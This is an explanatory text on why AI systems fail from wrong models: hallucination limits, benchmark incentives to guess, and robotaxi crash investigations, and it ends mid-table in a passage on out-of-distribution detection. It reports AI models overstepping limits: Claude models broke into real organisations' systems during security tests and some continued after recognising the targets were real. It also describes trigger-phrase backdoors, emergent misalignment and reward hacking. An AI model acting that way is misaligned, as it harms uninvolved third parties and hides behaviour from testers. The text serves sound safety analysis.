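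Newton's law presumably appears many times in language models' training data, but the models may not apply it without a cue. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer systems have since replaced all three models.

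### Facts that appear only once

Orbits follow a law that a better network can learn, but many facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that such facts put a lower limit on how often a language model makes false statements, even if everything in its training data is true.

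Their argument concerns base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Suppose that a fifth of the birthdays in the training data belong to people who appear only once. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text from the same source will belong to people who do not appear in the data at all. A base model still gives a date for these people, because it has learned that such texts contain one, and the date is almost always wrong.

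The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain a fact seen only once, and m is the number of plausible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the base model produces answers that it gives more than a certain probability and how often those answers occur in real text.

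For example, suppose there are 10 million training examples, of which 2 million contain a birthday seen only once. If δ is zero, then

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042 = 0.153

so at least 15 per cent of the statements are false. With a billion examples and the same s, the minimum is 19 per cent. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, and the formula gives no useful limit.

Unlike in the case of the car, the base model's class may well contain the true birthdays, but the data are not enough to identify them. More data helps with a particular person once it includes that person's birthday, but it also adds new people who appear only once, so s need not fall.

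The formula does not make false statements inevitable. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" makes none. It has a large δ, because "I don't know" appears much more often in its output than in ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective keeps δ small, since a base model with a large δ could fit its data better by rescaling its probabilities. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the limit that did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

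Kalai and colleagues also show how a limited model class leads to false statements. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", because its input is "out of" in both cases. Averaged over the two prompts, it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever data it trains on.

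A recent example is counting letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The extra steps let it count letters, which a single prediction could not do reliably.

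### Rewards for guessing

After learning to predict text, a language model goes through further training, which should teach it to admit when it does not know. According to Kalai and colleagues, false statements persist partly because most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but cannot lose one, so guessing is always the best strategy. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

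Suppose two systems each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, the first outputs "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 4 right. If only correct answers earn points, the second system scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second made 36 false statements and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a system has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

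p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is above t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, each wrong answer costs 9 points. The cautious system still scores 60, but the guesser now scores 64 − 36 × 9 = −260.

If a system guesses for this reason, its model of the world may be perfectly calibrated, and the fault lies in the objective. Knowing all the answers would still prevent the false statements, so the case passes the perfect-beliefs test, but better scoring would also prevent them without adding knowledge. The argument that guessing improves scores is sound. It is less clear how much this incentive contributes to false statements in practice, because the paper does not report an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the result.

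*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) gives some evidence that instructions matter. When explicitly told to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained. The older GPT-3.5-turbo made this error 6 per cent of the time, which fell to 4 per cent with an added mechanism that could block unsupported answers. The test used only 50 questions and models that were already old in 2026, so its results do not show how often the leading systems of that year answer when they should abstain. The instruction also makes the task easier than ordinary use, where nobody warns the system that an answer may be missing.

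### A narrow lesson that spreads

Broad training does not fully protect a system from what it learns afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the system about subjects unrelated to programming, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions.

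The controls suggest why. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it. In the original data, the assistant harmed users who trusted it, which fits both a narrow policy of writing insecure code and a broad policy of doing harm. The examples did not determine which policy the model should learn, much as the slow stops did not determine which curve the car should follow at high speed.

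In another version, the training answers were insecure only if the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The fine-tuned system then gave harmful answers to other questions when they contained the phrase, but almost never otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

Later work supports the idea that the system adopts a broader character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI identified an internal signal that was active on quotations from villainous characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model made such answers less frequent. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

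In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread of misaligned behaviour after a model learned to cheat on programming tasks. Stating in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer implied that it was the kind of assistant that breaks rules.

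More accurate beliefs about the world would not obviously prevent these harms, because a system may give dangerous advice while representing the danger correctly.

### How far broader data and reasoning help

Optimists expect these failures to shrink as training covers more of the world and systems reason for longer. The taxi experiments support the case for broader training, since a network trained on varied routes almost always recovered from detours, while one trained on less varied routes failed after a single detour. The letter-counting example supports the case for longer reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues report large gains from letting systems generate intermediate steps, especially on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. By early 2026, leading systems had answered International Mathematical Olympiad questions at gold-medal level.

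The same report describes their performance as "jagged", because these systems still failed at some tasks that seem much easier, such as counting the objects in a picture or reasoning about physical space. They also had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. This is similar to how the taxi gets lost after 60 moves, although nobody has shown that the two problems have the same cause.

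A model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning if the date appears nowhere in its training data. A system that searches the web can look it up, but if the search finds nothing, the system again has to choose between guessing and saying "I don't know".

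## Which real accidents came from wrong models?

Vafa and colleagues had a complete map of Manhattan's streets, so they could check a network's map against it. After a real accident, investigators first have to find out what assumptions the system's computations relied on, and many systems leave no record of these. They then have to determine whether the system would have done the same harm with correct assumptions. One of the few public records detailed enough for both tasks comes from a fatal crash in Arizona.

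### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline of what the car's software computed before the impact.

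The software first classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

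| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
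| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors therefore detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her sideways movement, which was the best evidence that she was crossing. The frequent changes also showed that the classification was uncertain, yet the software planned as if each new prediction were correct.

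According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and more trips would not have corrected the rule about past positions, because engineers had written it into the design. Uber changed the rule after the crash.

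A correct model would have prevented the death. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Braking at about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in that distance, and the software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision, but it did not brake hard. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, with no alert to the person in the driver's seat. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

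The car was about 22 m away when the pause began, by a rough calculation. Police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on this road, which would stop it from that speed in about 21 m. Immediate full braking would therefore at least have made the impact much slower. The prediction was correct by then, so this part of the failure came from the rules for acting on it.

### The people in charge of the car

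The NTSB named the probable cause as the failure of the operator, the person in the driver's seat, to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It did not name the classification or the braking rules as the probable cause. The operator had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

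The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the inattention that automation tends to cause as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

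The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

A correct prediction would have saved the woman's life, but an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes probably would have too. The wrong model was one of several conditions necessary for her death.

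### A confident prediction in Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving unit, crashed in Las Vegas after its software wrongly predicted another vehicle's movement. The robotaxi was approaching a passenger car that was edging towards its lane. According to Carrier Management (2025), the software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed down and steered to the right. But the car's driver had stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided. Nobody was hurt.

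The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) contains Zoox's explanation of the defect that led to a recall of its vehicles. When another vehicle crept out of a driveway and then stopped, a Zoox vehicle travelling at more than 40 mph could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the lane. The Zoox vehicle might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the prediction proved wrong.

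This is the clearest case of a faulty belief. With a correct prediction, the robotaxi would have had no reason to swerve around a moving car. Even without one, the software could have looked for a manoeuvre that was safe either way if it had given a substantial probability to each possibility.

Zoox did not explain in the filing why the prediction was too confident. The company may have had too few examples of drivers who creep forward and stop, or its model may not have been able to represent their hesitation. Zoox updated the software on all 270 affected vehicles within nine days of the crash, but said in the filing only that the update addressed the problem.

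### Robotaxis that passed school buses

A failure at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, is harder to attribute to a wrong model alone. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and to stay stopped while children get on or off. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo cars waiting for school buses sometimes drove on. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This had caused no such problem until a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a waiting car could wrongly infer that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

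Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from this behaviour. It recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. By Waymo's account, the cars would have stayed where they were if the software's prediction had been correct, so the case passes the perfect-beliefs test.

However, Waymo's remedy changed the cars' priorities, so that a car no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus with its signals on. Under that rule, a car that wrongly concluded it was blocking a bus would still have waited. The accident resulted from both a wrong prediction and a wrong priority, so correcting either would have prevented it.

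The problem continued after Waymo completed the update in November 2025. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

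This time the car had stopped correctly, and a human gave it the false information. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. There was no crash.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. If the inquiry finds other causes, then the explanation in the original filing covered only some of the incidents.

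### A flood that the car detected

Another Waymo recall followed an accident in which the car's belief was roughly right. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

The fault was apparently in the software's response and not in its information, but the filing is too vague to confirm this. "Might be too deep" could mean a probability of 5 per cent or of 80 per cent, and the filing gives no number. If the software computed 5 per cent where the water level justified 80, its estimate was wrong. Waymo's interim remedy didn't depend on which fault it was, because it kept the cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

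### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

The hardest case to classify involves language models, whose written reasoning gives investigators more to read than a car's predicted paths. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and found six runs in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access.

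In these tests, a model has to break into machines on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, told the models that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but did not limit where the models could look. The machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this.

When the models reached real computers, they at first treated the machines as part of the exercise. Their behaviour differed once there were signs that the targets were real.

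| Model | Runs | Conclusion about the target | What the model did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Real | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated, then real | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Its four runs all affected the same company, and during them the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the Mythos 5 run, harmful code ran on 15 real systems and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure. The internal research model compromised one company's application before stopping. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusions.

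A fourth incident came to light in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system in January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model accidentally broke its intended target, which made the task impossible, and tried eight times to quit. It had no way to quit, and it went on to find and enter a real machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, changed settings and viewed one person's personal information.

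### A false belief or a lack of care?

Anthropic considers the July incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. It found no sign that any model pursued its own goal, and says that in most cases the models did what the test asked while wrongly believing that the environment was not real. Security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target alone was not good evidence of a mistake. The internal research model's behaviour fits this account, because it stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

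The fourth incident fits too. According to SC Media, only 1 per cent of the model's blocks of reasoning mentioned the possibility that the machine belonged to an uninvolved third party. When Anthropic later questioned the model about the machine, it answered 79 per cent of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and otherwise that it was real but still part of the exercise. These answers are weaker evidence than the reasoning from the run itself, because a model can later give a plausible explanation that had no influence on what it did.

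The four Opus 4.7 runs are harder to explain this way. In each one, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. Anthropic says that models that continued after recognising this assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account mentions that assumption in only two of the four runs. If the model did not make that assumption in the other two, it continued despite knowing the fact that should have stopped it, and more accurate beliefs about the target would not obviously have helped.

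A false belief may still explain these two runs. Companies sometimes hire people to look for weaknesses in their real systems, so the model may have known that the target was real without knowing that nobody had given permission. Researchers could repeat the test in a properly sealed environment and truthfully tell the model that the owner has not agreed. If it stopped, the missing belief was about permission. Anthropic thinks it likely that the models would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope, but this is only a prediction.

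Mythos 5 did falsely believe that it was in a simulation, but how it reached that belief is troubling. Early in the run, it correctly reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and that this was "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and because the computers showed a date in 2026. If its training data ended before 2026, it may have taken the real date for a fake one because it had seen no text from that year, which would be an ordinary error of extrapolation. But it never revisited its conclusion that it was in a simulation, and it explained later signs of real activity as part of the script.

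A system that cares enough about harm to others does not need to be certain that a target is real before it stops. Suppose completing the exercise is worth 1 point and attacking an uninvolved company costs 100. For a system that is 95 per cent sure it is in a simulation, the expected value of continuing is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

so it should stop. It should continue only if the probability that the target is real is below about 1 per cent. Two clues as weak as an unfamiliar name and a surprising date could hardly justify that much confidence. Either Mythos 5 was badly overconfident, which is a fault in its model of the world, or it gave too little weight to the possible harm, which is a fault in its objective. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks might also favour whatever reasoning allows it to continue, and in that case a faulty objective would have produced the false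 belief.

Anthropic's judgement became harsher. In July it already said that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its environment. By September, SC Media reports, Anthropic was attributing harmful actions to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

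The evidence that false beliefs caused the behaviour is therefore strong for Opus 4.6 and the internal research model, and weak for at least two of the Opus 4.7 runs. Mythos 5 falls in between, since either correct beliefs or more caution would probably have stopped it. The research model, the newest of the three in the July disclosure, did stop, but only after going further than Anthropic would want. Anthropic also warns against concluding from this that newer models behave better, because the models faced different tasks in uncontrolled conditions.

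METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic says the initial agreement runs for eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts, and lets employees share confidential information with METR.

### The limits of incident reports

These cases became known through a crash, another visible failure or a company's search of its own records. If a robotaxi swerves into an empty lane because it wrongly predicts that a car will pull out, it has made the same mistake as the one in Las Vegas, but the incident will probably not appear in any recall report. The bus in Austin had cameras that photograph vehicles that fail to stop. A district without them would record fewer violations even if the cars behaved the same way.

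The number of known Claude incidents depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. Its first review missed a batch that contained the fourth incident, and staff found that batch only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

The numbers also don't give a useful rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but 141,006 is the number of runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Calculating how often Claude attacks a real system it comes across would require the number of runs in which it came across one. Waymo's 12 citations are similarly hard to interpret without the number of times its cars met a stopped school bus.

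Much of the evidence also comes from the companies responsible. The NTSB got its data on Uber's software from Uber. It checked the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, which agreed, but it had no similar way to check Uber's claim that newer software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The recall reports contain the manufacturers' explanations but not the underlying predictions. A company may also prefer one explanation to another. When a model attacks a real company, the problem sounds easier to fix if the model mistook the company for a fake one because of a wrong setting than if it correctly identified the company as real and continued. The first explanation therefore needs an outside check even if it is correct.

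Sometimes the company itself does not separate the causes of an incident. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a wrong priority and the second a wrong belief. Waymo's update changed both the priority and the recognition, and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so even if it prevented all such incidents, that would not show which fault had mattered.

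An experiment can separate such causes. Zech and colleagues changed only the pneumonia rates at two hospitals and measured how their X-ray network's performance changed. Nobody can repeat the crash in Tempe with only the prediction improved, or with only the operator paying attention. Investigators have to use simulations and arithmetic to estimate whether each change would have prevented the woman's death, and more than one could have been enough on its own. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of her death the wrong model caused, or to add up such shares across accidents.

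## Can a system notice that its model is failing and ask for help?

A system with a wrong model, such as the overconfident Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas, could still avoid harm if it got a warning that the model was unreliable in the current situation and had a safe way to respond.

Engineers can produce a warning that a model may be failing by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, or by scoring how much each input differs from the training data. They can also use the size of a model's past errors to put a margin around each new prediction.

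### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately for the same task. For neural networks, engineers usually train five or ten on the same data with different random starting weights, then average their predicted probabilities.

Suppose an ensemble has two networks. If both give a picture a 50 per cent probability of being a cat and 50 per cent of being a dog, the picture is probably ambiguous. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average is again 50 per cent, but this time the training data did not determine the answer. A standard formula separates the two cases:

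H(average of the predictions) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

H is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two options and 0 for certainty. The left side is 1 bit for both pictures, but all of it comes from the networks' own uncertainty for the ambiguous picture and from disagreement between the networks for the other. Disagreement therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty.

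Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well this works under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, at five strengths. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a network is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent confident, the gap is 20 points. The table gives the gap for the median distortion, followed by the gap that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

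| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 |
| Single network, scores rescaled | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 |

Rescaling divides all scores by a constant chosen on familiar images. Dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the results. Rescaling worked well for familiar images and mild distortions, but its calibration worsened quickly as the distortions became stronger. On advertising data with some categories replaced at random, rescaling made calibration worse than no correction.

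Ensembles usually did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensemble's advantage did not come just from its size. But every method became less reliable as the shift increased. In a test with DNA from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar kinds of bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65 per cent of the time when it was at least 90 per cent confident. These networks are old, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern: ensembles often improve calibration under moderate shift but can still fail confidently when the inputs have a different meaning from those in training.

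### When all the models make the same mistake

Disagreement reveals only errors that the models do not share. Suppose model k has the error b + e_k, where b is the same for all K models and the e_k are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then

typical disagreement = σ

typical error of the average = √(b² + σ²/K)

The disagreement does not depend on b, and adding more models does not reduce b. Suppose ten computers each fit a straight line to braking distances from their own 10,000 slow stops. Their predictions for 30 m/s will typically differ by about 8 cm, and all of them will be about 35 m too short. If the computers can also fit a v² term and have only 100 stops each, their predictions will typically differ by about 14 m, which is a clear warning.

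An ensemble is therefore a good way to find underspecification, as when the 50 copies of ResNet-50 gave very different results on pixelated images. It is probably a poor way to find shortcuts, because ten pneumonia networks trained on the same X-rays would probably all learn to recognise the hospital, and could then all give the same wrong diagnosis. Mixing different kinds of model can help, since the predictions of a straight line and a v² curve would differ by 35 m at 30 m/s. But the engineers would have to include a model without the flaw, and they may not know what the flaw is.

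Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model gets more familiar data. With unlimited data, the model becomes certain of its parameters, but it can still encounter unfamiliar inputs. In their tests, a Bayesian classifier that distinguished aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as it got more training data.

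### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score is too low. The simplest score is the classifier's highest class probability. Another common one measures how far the network's internal signals are from those of the nearest class:

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of signals just before the network's output, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes how much they normally vary. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs pass.

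Both scores work only if a classifier responds differently to unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues point out that training does not require this, because a classifier learns only the features that help to separate its own classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score distinguished the dogs from familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs.

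Confidence scores also do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. A photograph of a dog with a ball may get a low score because two labels fit, although the training data contain many such photographs. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. With confidence scores, more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar images also passed on average.

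Larger networks learn more features, which helps in detecting unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images to measure how much information the signals from the largest network they tested contained. On a difficult set of images, the classifier's AUC was still below 0.95, and no detector that relies on these signals could do better.

One could also train a system on examples of unfamiliar things. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label everything else "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of that class. It correctly labelled bottles and cans "other" but failed on hamsters and mice. In another experiment, training a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved most detection results but reduced accuracy on distorted images of familiar things by more than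 10 per cent. This is a serious drawback for a car, which should be able to recognise a pedestrian in fog as well as detect that the image is unusual.

### What familiar data cannot show

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each input is under the training distribution, and raise an alarm for improbable inputs. But whether an input is likely to be unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

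p_new(x) / p_train(x)

The training data contain information only about p_train. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers that follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If unfamiliar inputs follow the same curve centred on 2, the best rule treats high numbers as suspicious and has an AUC of 0.92. If the curve is centred on −2 instead, the same rule has an AUC of 0.08. A perfect model of the familiar data leads to a rule that treats numbers far from 0 in either direction as suspicious, which has an AUC of 0.86 in both cases.

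Li and colleagues use the first case to show that a deliberately wrong model of the familiar data can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect model can. But nobody could choose which wrong model to use without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which weakens this objection to generative models. Without that knowledge, a score of 0.86 in both cases is a reasonable compromise. Li and colleagues also found, however, that a modern image generator failed badly as a detector.

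The example also shows why detection may be impossible to learn perfectly. The familiar data look the same in both cases, so a method trained only on those data must produce the same rule for both, and no single rule is best in each. Fang and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a method can approach the best possible detector. For ordinary fully connected networks, if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

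Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, and the theorem does not guarantee success with a realistic amount of data. The paper also gives a more hopeful result for images when the familiar ones clearly differ in meaning from the unfamiliar ones. A network trained on cats and trucks may therefore be able to detect X-rays as unfamiliar, but a lynx would be much harder to detect.

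### Tests from 2026

The results of recent tests depend heavily on the setting. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, without first showing them any examples of unfamiliar recordings. Classifiers' scores did not reliably detect realistic shifts, as Li and colleagues would predict, but generative models did. The scores did help find familiar recordings that were hard to classify, so the paper recommends combining classifiers' scores with generative models.

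The broadest of these tests, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), covered 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Digitally changing the colour of unfamiliar objects in images, such as ink marks, was alone enough to change how well the methods detected them. Methods based on internal signals had the largest drops in performance. An engineer who tests a detector with black ink therefore cannot assume that it will work as well with red ink.

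The way a network is trained also affects how well detection works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detection methods to 56 networks and found that advanced training recipes made detection worse. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector changed in 7 of 13 settings. But Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, found that extra training improved detection on photographs of plant diseases without reducing accuracy on familiar ones. An engineer can confirm such an improvement only for the kinds of unfamiliar input in the test.

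### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction does not try to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. It adds a margin to each prediction, based on how wrong the model was on earlier cases. The engineers set aside n cases with known answers that they did not use in training, measure the model's error on each, and sort the errors by size. For a permitted failure rate α, the margin is

q = the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest

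where the brackets mean rounding up. The system then reports its prediction plus or minus q.

For example, with 99 cases and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, q is the 95th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that it is among the 95 smallest, and so within the margin.

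The guarantee holds even when the model is wrong. The car that can learn only straight lines would get a margin of about 1.0 m for stops from 5 to 10 m/s, and the true distance would be within this margin of its prediction 95 per cent of the time. But the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the guarantee "distribution-free but not distribution-shift-free". Exchangeability fails at 30 m/s, where the car's interval of 27.7 ± 1.0 m is far from the true distance of 63 m.

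If only the mix of situations changes, engineers can reweight the errors they have already measured. As with the training data, this works only if those measurements include some fast stops.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose one stop in 1,000 is from motorway speed, both in the engineers' data and on the road. Intervals that miss all of these stops can still be right 95 per cent of the time overall. A 5 per cent failure rate may therefore sound safe even if all the failures occur in the most dangerous situations.

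### Most alarms are false

Unfamiliar cases are usually rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one case in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar cases and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of familiar ones. In a million decisions, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Familiar | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

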